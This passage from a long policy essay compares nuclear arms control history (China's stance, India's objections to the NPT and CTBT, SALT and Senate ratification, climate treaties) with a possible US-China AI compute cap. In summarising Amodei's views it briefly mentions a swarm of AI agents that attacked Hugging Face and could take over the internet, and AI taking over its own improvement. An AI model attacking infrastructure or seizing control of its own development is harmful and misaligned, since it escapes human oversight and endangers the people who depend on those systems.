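Two-way talks did not last long either. American and Chinese officials held arms control consultations on 6 November 2023, and Washington proposed another round. On 17 July 2024 the foreign ministry said China was putting off that round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan (Liang, 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US*, suspects that Taiwan was not the only reason, since earlier official and unofficial talks between the two countries' experts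 had gone badly.

In its paper that same month, the foreign ministry urged Washington and Moscow to keep New START working and try to extend it. Beijing wanted to preserve the treaty that limited the two larger arsenals without joining it. This position is consistent with the argument that the countries with the most weapons should cut first, and it also suits a country whose own arsenal is growing.

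### More warheads, the same condition

China had more than 600 warheads in 2026, about twice as many as in 2020, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. American and Russian stocks fell slightly between 2020 and 2026, so each country's advantage over China shrank from about 20 to 1 to about 8 to 1.

In November 2025 China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the government's first white paper on arms control in twenty years. In it, the government repeats that the largest arsenals must shrink first and accuses "a certain country" of seeking absolute strategic superiority. It says China keeps its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security" and will never enter an arms race. It also claims that China has carried out the fewest tests of any nuclear-weapon state, although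 the Arms Control Association counts 45 for both China and Britain.

The white paper was also the first official account of nuclear policy since the rapid growth of China's forces became public, as the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the “new era”* points out. It gives no warhead count, and the government argues that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers. That position is far from the strict verification that Huang proposed. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, warns that the document may disappoint people who hoped for more detail, but thinks such detail was never likely.

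A "minimum" arsenal can grow without any change in its purpose. Suppose, using invented figures, that China wants 50 warheads to reach their targets after an American first strike. If the strike destroys 60 per cent of its force and missile defences stop 30 per cent of the rest, China needs about 180 warheads. If better American weapons and defences raise those losses to 80 and 50 per cent, it needs 500. This may explain much of the increase in China's arsenal, and why Beijing has complained about missile defences since at least 1996. But nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows what losses it plans for, so the same reasoning could justify almost any number.

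Since New START expired, no treaty has limited American or Russian strategic forces. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still called for step-by-step disarmament and "undiminished security for all" in its 2026 report on China's implementation of the NPT. On 19 November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met for more than an hour in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders.

Xi called for the prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, much as China had in 1963. He also proposed regular high-level exchanges among the three powers and a crisis communication channel, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. The White House said the leaders had agreed to hold dialogues on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and reducing nuclear risks, and had reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought",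 words the five recognised nuclear powers had already endorsed in January 2022. The leaders announced no limits on weapons, and China still insists that Washington and Moscow make substantial cuts first. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said Trump's showmanship could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks, according to an Associated Press report in The Straits Times.

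Catching up seems to have made China more willing to talk, but not yet to accept a numerical limit. In 2020 it would not send a diplomat to three-way talks, and in 2026 its president joined them. But one meeting is weak evidence. Xi was already hosting the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and an exchange of views committed him to nothing. China still has an eighth of its rivals' warheads, so if it joins limits once it has what it needs, it may not think it has enough yet.

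Tong Zhao argues that Xi and his circle also see an arsenal larger than deterrence requires as a way to make Washington respect China and accept its rise. If he is right, there may be no particular number of warheads that Beijing considers enough, because it wants a change in American behaviour.

### The same argument about AI

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement. Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

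In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Like China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, the agreement restricted use without limiting what either side could build. The agreement on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting is of the same type.

Beijing responded much more coolly in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI and continued limits on chip sales to China. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He said all parties should promote "the open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all".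 He did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did.

The Chinese commerce ministry was blunter in a related dispute that month. When American agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation to copy American models' abilities, the ministry called the claim groundless and accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Chinese officials had made the same accusation of monopoly about nuclear weapons in 1963.

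The harshest attack on Amodei's essay came from Global Times, a state-run newspaper whose editorials are often more combative than official statements and do not commit the government. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of measures to contain China. In effect, it charged that Washington would widen the gap before negotiating, so that China would be further behind when any limit was agreed. Huang made much the same accusation in 1982 against the leading power in an arms race.

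Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the US-based Asia Society Policy Institute, made a similar point less polemically. She told the Associated Press that China and the United States each want to avoid depending on technology the other can cut off. She said it is hard to see, from Beijing's side, what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to advanced computing.

Chinese leaders seem to worry about the risks of AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main intelligence agency, recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage them. But a government can consider a technology dangerous and still distrust a rival's plan to control it, as China did in 1963, when it called for the abolition of nuclear weapons and kept building its first bomb.

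The comparison with nuclear weapons has weaknesses too. Beijing does not seem to have published an AI version of the 1982 package that states how large an American cut would bring China in. Its main demand is that Washington lift chip restrictions, which would let China expand its computing power without requiring any American reduction. In 1963 it proposed a worldwide ban on exports of nuclear weapons and the data for making them, but it now objects to export controls that other countries impose in the name of security. Each position would have narrowed the gap China faced at the time, or at least kept it from widening.

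Washington could make a compute cap easier for Beijing to accept by relaxing its chip controls, but then it would have to rely on the cap alone to limit China's computing power. If Beijing does join limits once it has what it needs, as it may have done in 1996, what it needs for AI is probably a domestic chip supply that no foreign government could cut off. It could promise to restrict how it uses AI without securing that supply first, much as it pledged no first use of nuclear weapons on the day of its first test.

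## India's case against the nuclear treaties

China already qualified as a nuclear power under the NPT when it joined in 1992. India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962, first exploded a nuclear device in 1974, more than seven years too late to qualify. It refused to sign the NPT and later the CTBT, calling both unequal, and tested again in May 1998.

### A line drawn in the past

Article IX of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The treaty opened for signature eighteen months after that date, so no government could qualify by rushing to test a device. The date is almost impossible to change because any amendment needs the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states.

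The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept international inspections to prove that they are not building them. In return, Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology and promises them the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and know-how. Article VI commits all members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline. India's ambassador Azim Hussain complained at the United Nations in May 1968 that the obligations all fell on the states without nuclear weapons.

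Those states did have one source of leverage, because the treaty's first term lasted 25 years and members then had to decide whether to extend it. *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Mistry 1998) describes an Indonesian proposal, with eleven co-sponsors, to renew it for 25 years at a time, which would have kept that leverage. On 11 May 1995 the members instead made the treaty permanent. In exchange, the nuclear powers accepted principles that included a test ban by 1996 and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. These were political promises with no legal force, and China carried out a nuclear test four days after the extension.

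India had stayed away from the conference. In October its prime minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, complained that the members had extended the treaty without obtaining even an expression of intent to abolish nuclear weapons. He overstated the point, since the principles named abolition as the "ultimate goal", though they set no date.

### Ghose's objections to the test ban

India had called for an end to nuclear testing since 1954, and in 1994 it supported the CTBT without making its signature depend on disarmament. Its demands grew after the NPT decision, and Arundhati Ghose, its ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, presented them through 1996.

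India wanted the test ban to commit the nuclear powers to eliminating their weapons within a set time. By August it had softened this, saying it did not insist on a rigid timetable and would accept a commitment that led to negotiations. Britain, France and the United States refused even to strengthen the wording of the preamble.

Ghose also objected that the treaty banned only explosions. *The scope of CTBT*, an article in the Indian magazine Outlook, explains that India wanted to delete the word "explosion" so that the ban would also cover laboratory tests and computer simulation. The advanced states could use these to replace explosions, while India had far less test data to work from. The United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996) summarizes her 20 June speech, in which she said the "technological preferences of the nuclear-weapon States" were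 shaping the treaty more than the needs of disarmament. Nobody could have verified compliance with the broader ban she wanted. India had asked for an effectively verifiable treaty in 1993, but by March 1996 it was arguing that the limits of verification should not hold back the ban.

The most bitter dispute was over when the treaty would take effect. A draft of 28 May required ratification by 37 states that hosted certain monitoring stations, including India. On 20 June Ghose announced that India would not sign, and six days later India withdrew its stations, which would have taken it off the list. On 28 June the chairman produced a new draft with the list of 44 states, again including India, that ended up in the treaty.

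Britain, Russia and China had pressed for a rule of this kind, with Pakistan's support, because they did not want to give up testing while another state capable of testing remained free to do so. The chairman assured India that the rule did not legally bind a country that stayed out, but India still saw it as coercion and feared that it might lead to sanctions. The news agency IPS quoted Ghose as saying, "You are giving us a veto we do not want." Mistry quotes India's UN representative as saying that without the rule India would have let the treaty go forward. Instead India blocked the text in Geneva, and Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. Ghose told the Assembly that India would never sign, "not now, not later".

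### Fairness and security

Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, defended India's 1998 nuclear tests in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), he made two arguments that are easy to confuse but would justify different things.

He argued from fairness that all nations have an equal claim to security. If nuclear weapons make the five recognised powers safer, he asked, why would they be dangerous in Indian hands? He wrote that many states without their own nuclear weapons were protected by an ally's, which left only Africa and southern Asia without nuclear protection. He called this "international nuclear apartheid". In his view, making the NPT permanent had also made the inequality permanent.

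India's security argument was about China and Pakistan. China attacked India in 1962, tested its first bomb two years later, and then helped Pakistan with nuclear and missile technology. Singh thought Washington either would not or could not stop that help. He called India the only country sandwiched between two nuclear powers, but Mongolia borders only Russia and China, which both have nuclear weapons.

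India could argue from both fairness and security for decades because global disarmament would have answered both concerns. Smaller concessions would have addressed only one. If the five powers had agreed to disarm by 2030, India would have had much of the fairness it wanted, but it would have faced a nuclear-armed China for another three decades. If China had stopped helping Pakistan, India would have been safer, but the NPT would have remained just as unequal.

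The fairness argument also has implications Singh did not want. If every state has an equal right to nuclear weapons, Pakistan has it too, and China did not wrong Pakistan by helping it exercise that right. Singh accepted that Pakistan was now a nuclear-weapon state, but he attacked China's help as a "flagrant violation" of the NPT, a treaty whose legitimacy he denied.

### What India's critics replied

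The NPT's defenders say the bargain gives non-nuclear states security as well as civilian technology. A country that gives up the bomb is safer if its rivals give it up too, and inspections let it check whether they have. Brazil and Argentina could both benefit this way. Mistry found that Indian officials privately did not want the NPT to collapse, and one Indian newspaper article argued that the country was better off with only seven or eight nuclear states in the world. But the bargain gave India little protection from the two rivals it worried about most, since the treaty let China keep its weapons and Pakistan had not joined.

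The test ban was also less one-sided than Ghose suggested. John Holum, who ran the American arms control agency, said it would severely restrict or end the development of several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered X-ray laser. Many non-aligned countries shared India's complaints about disarmament but signed anyway.

Other critics thought India was using principled arguments to keep its options open. The American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, called India's position "insincere" in August 1996, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (1996). In *The Pralay Mythology*, a discussion published by Outlook India, one participant said of the Indian side, "we had no intention of going along with CTBT."

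Ghose later gave these critics some support. In *India and the CTBT negotiations*, a talk to Indian scientists, Ghose (2015) acknowledged that many had doubted India's sincerity, perhaps because it had always insisted on keeping its nuclear option. She thought Rao had probably joined the negotiations to buy time for a test. In 1994, a committee of former heads of India's atomic energy commission had recommended that the government either approve tests or keep the option open. By early 1996, she said, India's scientists and security officials feared that the treaty would trap the country and close that option, which was a major reason India withdrew its support.

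Even so, the principle was more than a pretence. In a 1994 poll of the Indian elite, 33 per cent wanted an open nuclear arsenal, and 57 per cent preferred the existing policy of keeping the ability to build one without doing so. More than half of that second group would have given up that ability in return for a disarmament timetable. They made up about a third of the whole sample, roughly as many as wanted an open arsenal.

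The timing of India's objections also points to domestic politics. As late as March 1996, India told the Conference on Disarmament that it did not consider nuclear weapons essential to its security. In June, weeks after an election produced a weak minority government, it cited national security as a reason for not signing the test-ban treaty. Mistry thinks India might well have signed if the treaty had been ready in 1994 or early 1995, when the government had a majority and no election to face. India had long called for disarmament, but its diplomats made it a condition for signing only when signing had become politically dangerous and India seemed about to lose its chance to test.

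### The tests and what followed

The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party came to power in March 1998. India carried out three underground nuclear explosions on 11 May and two more on 13 May, and Pakistan responded with its own tests on 28 and 30 May. A critic in the South Asian magazine Himal argued that India had been safer before the tests than ten years earlier, because relations with China had improved. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the decision to test to a new consensus among India's leaders that they needed nuclear weapons, and to a public desire for recognition. It suggests that another government might eventually have done the same.

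After its tests, India became much friendlier to the test ban. It declared a moratorium, and Singh wrote that India now accepted the substance of the treaty and only its signature was missing. In September 1998, two years after Ghose's "not now, not later", Vajpayee told the United Nations that India was ready to conclude talks on joining. India never signed, and the US Senate's rejection of the treaty in 1999 removed much of the pressure to do so. But its offer to accept the ban so soon after testing suggests that India minded an unequal treaty less once it had the data it wanted.

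The punishment for the tests was real but short. American law required President Bill Clinton to cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit to both India and Pakistan, and Japan froze new loans. The UN Security Council declared that neither country could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining sanctions in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

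In 2005 Bush went further and offered India civilian nuclear trade. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to international inspection and to continue its moratorium on testing. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that control exports of nuclear equipment, exempted India from its rule against supplying states that do not accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. The group had formed in response to India's 1974 test. Ten years after its second round of tests, India had kept its weapons and gained the main benefit that Article IV promises NPT members.

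India probably received the waiver more for its importance than for its tests, since it had a large market and Washington saw it as a counterweight to China. Pakistan tested in the same month as India, asked for similar treatment and did not get it. A government close to building a bomb could easily conclude from India's case that the penalties fade, but a small state could not count on the same forgiveness. Since 1998 only North Korea has joined the states that have openly tested, so if India's example encouraged others, few of them went that far.

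### Why a closing door invites a rush

A ban can push a state into doing what it forbids. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government thinks there is an even chance it will one day need a nuclear weapon. If the need arose, having one would be worth 100. Testing costs 40 in money and sanctions.

A government that can test whenever it likes does best to wait. There is an even chance that it will never need to test, and if it does need to, testing leaves it 60 ahead, so waiting is worth 30 on average. Testing now is worth only 10, because the government gives up 40 for certain in return for an even chance of 100. But if a treaty is about to ban testing for good, waiting is worth nothing and testing now is the better choice, so the ban leads a government that might never have tested to do so.

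This applies only to states close to a weapon. If the drawbacks of a test came to 60 instead of 40, the government would lose by testing early and would let the deadline pass. A deadline therefore stops states that are far from a weapon but leads those that are close to test sooner. India was close. China and France were close to the warheads they wanted, and both finished testing before they signed the CTBT.

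The NPT avoided a rush to test by setting a cutoff date that had already passed. This created a permanent grievance, because a state that narrowly missed the date could never become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, whatever it did later.

Negotiators of a compute cap would also have to choose between a past and a future cutoff date. If the treaty froze each country's chip count on a future date, both sides would buy as many chips as they could before then. The leading power, with more money and better suppliers, could probably buy more. A past date would prevent this, but governments would have to agree on how many chips each had then and switch off those they had added since. If the treaty instead capped the size of training runs and let companies keep existing models, a company just under the limit would gain most by finishing one larger run before the cap began.

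China would have more bargaining power over a compute cap than India had over the nuclear treaties, because no cap would be useful without China's agreement. In 1996 the test-ban negotiators changed the text to meet some of China's concerns about on-site inspections but would not reopen the clause that India objected to. Ghose also understood that Washington had promised China data from non-explosive tests to win its support. From the start of compute talks, Beijing could refuse a cut-off date in the past, or ask for chips in return for accepting one. It would not need to race to beat a deadline set by others, because it could withhold its signature until it was ready, as it did with the test ban.

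Chinese negotiators would still share one of India's difficulties because of American chip controls. India discussed the test ban while sanctions restricted its access to nuclear technology, and Ghose recalled that trust was "spectacularly absent".

Countries that had no part in writing a compute treaty would be in the position India was in under the nuclear treaties. If Washington and Beijing set a cap for themselves and then pressed everyone else to accept a lower one, India could repeat most of the arguments in Singh's article. The two powers might want to require such countries to ratify the treaty before it took effect, as the CTBT did, so that neither power had to accept limits while a third country built freely. But any one of those countries could then block the cap by refusing to ratify.

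## American demands for equal numbers

The United States once signed an arms agreement that allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers, and Congress asked presidents not to do it again. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev ended the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) by signing a treaty on missile defences and an Interim Agreement that froze long-range missile launchers for five years.

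### The freeze of 1972

Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes the Interim Agreement as a stopgap while the two sides negotiated a fuller agreement. Each side could keep the launchers it had or was already building. Either side could add submarine missiles, up to a ceiling, only by scrapping older missiles. The Soviet Union kept more launchers because it had more at signing.

| | United States | Soviet Union | American share of the Soviet figure |
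| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 | 65 per cent |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 740 | 89 per cent |
| Both together | 1,710 | 2,358 | 73 per cent |
| Submarine launchers after all permitted swaps | 710 | 950 | 75 per cent |
| Modern missile submarines after all permitted swaps | 44 | 62 | 71 per cent |

Overall, the United States got slightly more than the 70 per cent that Japan's navy had asked for in 1921. The Soviet land-based figure was an American estimate, because Moscow would not supply one. Under the text in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*, each side used its own "national technical means", mostly satellites, to check the other.

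Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, defended these numbers at a White House briefing for Congress on 15 June, which the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* cites. He argued that the United States had about twice as many warheads, since it had begun putting several on each missile and aiming each at its own target. It also had about 450 long-range bombers to the Soviet Union's 140. The agreement did not count bombers, or the American aircraft in Europe and on carriers that could reach Soviet territory. The United States had also stopped adding land-based launchers in 1967 while the Soviet Union was still building them, so the freeze mainly stopped the Soviets.

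Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State, thought the administration was accepting a permanent disadvantage in launchers in return for a temporary advantage in warheads. The agreement fixed launcher numbers but allowed both sides to modernise, so Soviet engineers could still learn to put several warheads on a missile. Soviet missiles were also much bigger, so they could eventually carry more warheads each. As Jackson had feared, the Soviet Union tested missiles with multiple warheads in 1973 and began deploying them in 1975.

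Jackson proposed an amendment to the resolution approving the agreement, urging the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to levels "inferior" to the Soviet limits. The Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35, and it became part of Public Law 92-448 on 30 September (reprinted as *Congressional Joint Resolution on the Interim Agreement*, 1973). According to *The Aftermath of SALT*, the administration eventually supported the amendment, and Congress also committed itself to vigorous weapons research. The amendment was not binding, but a president would need the Senate's votes for any new treaty.

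### Equal ceilings and a new complaint

Gerald Ford, Nixon's successor, met Jackson's condition in November 1974. At Vladivostok he and Brezhnev agreed that each country could have up to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could be missiles carrying several warheads. A year later, negotiators were working from the *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975, Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library), whose contents list includes articles on both limits.

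Making the numbers equal required concessions elsewhere. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains that the United States had to defend allies overseas, in Western Europe and Japan, while Soviet allies were neighbours, which made it hard to decide what counted as equal forces. At Vladivostok, Brezhnev stopped insisting that American aircraft based near Soviet territory count towards the limit, and Ford let the Soviet Union keep its very large missiles, a type the United States did not have.

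Jackson now objected that the ceiling was too high, and that the Soviets could carry more warheads on an equal number of missiles. Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979, which limited each side to 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250. The Soviet Union would have had to retire about 250 of these, and the United States about 30. But the Soviets kept 308 very large missiles that could each carry ten warheads. Those alone could deliver 3,080 warheads, compared with about 2,150 on all American land-based missiles.

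According to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT II*, the treaty's supporters thought that the two countries' forces were essentially equal in power, so small disparities in particular weapons were unimportant. Opponents thought that the United States was falling behind and that even small disparities were dangerous. Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside in January 1980, after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and the Senate never voted on it.

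The American critics, like those in Japan after 1930, were not satisfied when they got nearly the number they had asked for. Jackson's complaint about warheads was arithmetically correct, but the United States had an advantage in submarines and bombers. Whether SALT II looked unequal or roughly fair depended on whether one counted only land-based missiles or all the forces on both sides.

### Thirty-four senators

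The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. If all 100 are present, 67 must vote in favour, so 34 can block it. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a president needs votes from the other party, sometimes many.

The CTBT shows how that can go wrong. Bill Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997, and Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings on it for two years. Democrats kept demanding a vote. At the end of September 1999 the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered them one within two weeks. They accepted, then found that Republican opponents had been quietly collecting votes against the treaty for months.

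Opponents argued that nobody could verify the ban because a country could muffle a small explosion in an underground cavity. The United States would then keep its word while others learned from secret tests. They argued too that American warheads were ageing, and that scientists could not yet be sure of maintaining them without explosions. The directors of the weapons laboratories told senators that stockpile stewardship was promising but would take years to show that it worked. The Clinton administration replied that muffled tests would teach others little, and that the United States could withdraw if it ever lost confidence in a vital warhead. The National Research Council's 2012 findings supported the administration on the stockpile.

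When defeat became obvious, Clinton asked for a delay, and 62 senators signed a letter supporting one. Changing the schedule required unanimous consent, which a few Republicans refused. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator answering "present". Only four Republicans voted for it. Clinton had survived an impeachment trial eight months earlier, and few Republicans wanted to give him a victory.

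The hurried schedule doesn't fully explain the defeat. The treaty fell 19 votes short, and Richard Lugar, a Republican who had spent years promoting arms control, opposed it for its substance as well as the rush. The Senate turned down a limit that would have preserved the American lead in test data because enough senators doubted that others would obey it or preferred to keep the option of testing.

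New START did better in the Senate, which approved it in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. Barack Obama had signed it with Russia that April, so senators had more than eight months to study it. The treaty set an equal ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads for two countries that already had roughly equal forces, and allowed 18 inspections a year. Obama also promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. Jon Kyl, the Republican who had led the negotiations over that money, voted no anyway, but Lugar led the Republicans who voted yes.

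A president can avoid the two-thirds rule by making an executive agreement, as Nixon did with the Interim Agreement. A 1961 law required Congress to approve any agreement limiting American arms, but simple majorities in both houses were enough. Presidents sometimes act without Congress, but a successor can then leave the agreement just as easily, as Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018.

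A compute cap might not count as a limit on arms, since private companies own most AI chips. Washington would still need legal power to make those companies obey, which would probably require a new law. Trump and Xi could announce a cap without Congress, but Beijing would have reason to ask whether it would last beyond January 2029, when Trump's term ends.

### Equality when the United States is ahead

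Jackson wanted to stop the United States from accepting lower limits than the Soviet Union. The United States has more compute, so nearly every proposed compute cap would satisfy him. In the earlier example, where the leading power has 100 units and the trailing power has 10, a freeze would satisfy him because it keeps the United States ten times ahead. A common ceiling of 50 would too, since neither side would have the lower limit.

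But that ceiling would make the leading power switch off half its compute while the trailing power increased its own fivefold. Jackson's amendment is no guide to whether the United States should accept that, because the country had no lead in missile launchers to give up at the time. A senator could support equal limits with Russia on principle but oppose them with China because they would end the American lead. The Senate has usually demanded rules that treat a rival no more gently than the United States, as in the Byrd–Hagel resolution of 1997 on climate treaties, and an equal compute ceiling would meet that demand.

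Critics would soon repeat their second complaint, that equal totals can hide an imbalance. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If each country had 50 units and five competing American companies split theirs equally, each company would have 10, while China could put all 50 into one project. Any chips China had hidden would add to its advantage.

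### Winning and denying

On 13 September 2026, Trump played down calls to slow AI development, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News. Five days earlier, Bessent had given a reason that depended on China's behavior: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that, on an optimistic reading, Chinese cooperation could change that calculation. On a pessimistic reading, Bessent would find another reason not to pause.

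The administration has been less single-minded than Trump's language suggests. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, it has been willing to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips and has held back from sanctions over distillation, partly because Beijing can restrict the rare earths that American weapons need. At home, the Center for American Progress says, it has created a secret licensing system for the most advanced American models that is compulsory in practice, and has used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. So the government sometimes slows American companies down, but it has not agreed to do so in return for anything from China.

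Several Washington policy groups think the United States should never accept a compute cap. R Street Institute welcomes talks and sees value in a crisis channel, but opposes any binding limit. Besides the naval treaties, it cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, after which the Soviet Union secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. Japan announced that it was leaving the naval treaties, whereas the countries that obeyed the weapons convention did not see the Soviet cheating. The example is serious, but the convention had no inspections. It shows what happens when states rely on promises, and is weaker evidence against a compute cap with inspectors in the data centres. How much weaker depends on whether the inspectors could find hidden sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten doubt they could find all of them.

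Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts will make American companies comply. They add that because China is behind, it would benefit from slowing everyone else while it speeds up. They would instead deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and trained staff. They estimate that these chokepoints would lose half their force in five to ten years. According to their own note, an AI model largely drafted the part of the article that contains this estimate.

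Their argument depends almost entirely on China cheating. If both sides obeyed a freeze, China would stay behind, so Salib expects Beijing to refuse one. They cite China's record on trade agreements and Soviet violations of arms treaties as evidence that China would cheat, and those are fair reasons to demand inspections. But China's negotiators have not put a cap on the agenda, which is odd if Beijing thinks it has so much to gain from one.

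### Slowing only as far as the lead allows

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI progress and stay ahead. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company, that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments finally seek an agreement with China. He worries that AI is beginning to build its own successors, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet.

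Amodei sets a limit on the second step. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and summarises his view that democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, he thinks, Chinese developers would take the risks American companies were avoiding and could end up able to dominate democracies militarily. He wants to enlarge the lead by restricting chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping smuggling and remote access, and protecting model weights from theft. He thinks this could widen the gap over three to five years, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). McGuire also favours widening the lead before negotiating.

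Amodei says that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger, but the American lead is shorter than that. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lead at six to seven months. If American companies halved their pace and China kept its own, the lead would vanish in about 13 months, and the companies would have gained only six or seven months. Wider chip controls might give them more time, but over three to five years, and Amodei expects the danger much sooner.

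The calculation assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on America's, but ChinaTalk argues that it does. It estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American releases. If American companies held back each model for another six months, their rivals would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the true gap might not shrink much.

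Giving up compute would also slow progress less than one might expect. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, halving the compute behind the best model would set it back about 0.12 points, or two and a half months of recent progress. Slower experiments would add to that loss. Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, puts the American hardware advantage at nine to one. He expects it to matter more as AI systems do more of the research, because a country with more chips can run more of those systems. If he and ChinaTalk are right, Amodei's own rule would allow a longer slowdown than the gap between released models suggests.

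Bauschard doubts the rule itself, asking what exactly China would lead in, by how much and for how long, since one country might have the better model and the other more factories using AI. He also warns that Beijing could act against Taiwan before an overwhelming American lead became permanent. Amodei has a commercial interest too, because Chinese models compete with Anthropic's, though a slowdown would also cost Anthropic money.

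Global agreement is the hardest of Amodei's steps. According to Kumari, he thinks any deal must either have strong verification or be narrow enough that cheating would bring no decisive military advantage. His options range from banning particular dangerous uses to limiting how fast AI may improve itself, and he considers a broad limit on development much harder because the incentive to break it would be enormous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed American legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and coordination with China while keeping the export controls.

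### Discussing the pace

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, so it should fear nationwide chaos from a runaway AI, most likely one built in an American laboratory. The two governments would not need to trust each other to discuss how to prevent this shared danger.

It recommended that they set up an emergency line, define a "genuine security threat" from AI, form a working group on pace, publish research on controlling AI, and have their presidents issue a joint statement. China's state broadcaster had suggested the same distinction between security threats and mere competition, and said any rules must bind American companies equally. September's summit did not define a threat or mention pace. None of the recommendations sets a number, so a government could accept all five without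 deciding who gets how much compute.

Members of Congress have mostly taken up narrower questions. In September, lawmakers were considering penalties for Chinese companies that copied American models, NDTV reported, and the Center for American Progress noted that some wanted hearings on the Hugging Face attack. Ansari went much further in November, calling for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Congress could pass such a pause with ordinary majorities and the president's signature, but it would bind only American companies, which is what R Street warns against.

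## Differentiated duties in the climate treaties

The climate treaties of the 1990s gave rich countries heavier duties than poor ones, a kind of bargain American senators usually reject. Under this principle, which diplomats call common but differentiated responsibilities, all states share a duty to deal with a problem, but those that did more to cause it, or can do more about it, carry more of the work. A trailing AI power could use the same principle to ask for a compute cap that binds it later or less tightly.

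### The 1992 convention and Kyoto

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in 1992. Article 3 (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*) ties each country's duties to its "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" and says developed countries "should take the lead". In the preamble, governments also accepted that developing countries' share of global emissions would grow as they met their needs. In 1992 the countries that had emitted the most were also the richest, so it hardly mattered whether a government based its argument on responsibility or capability.

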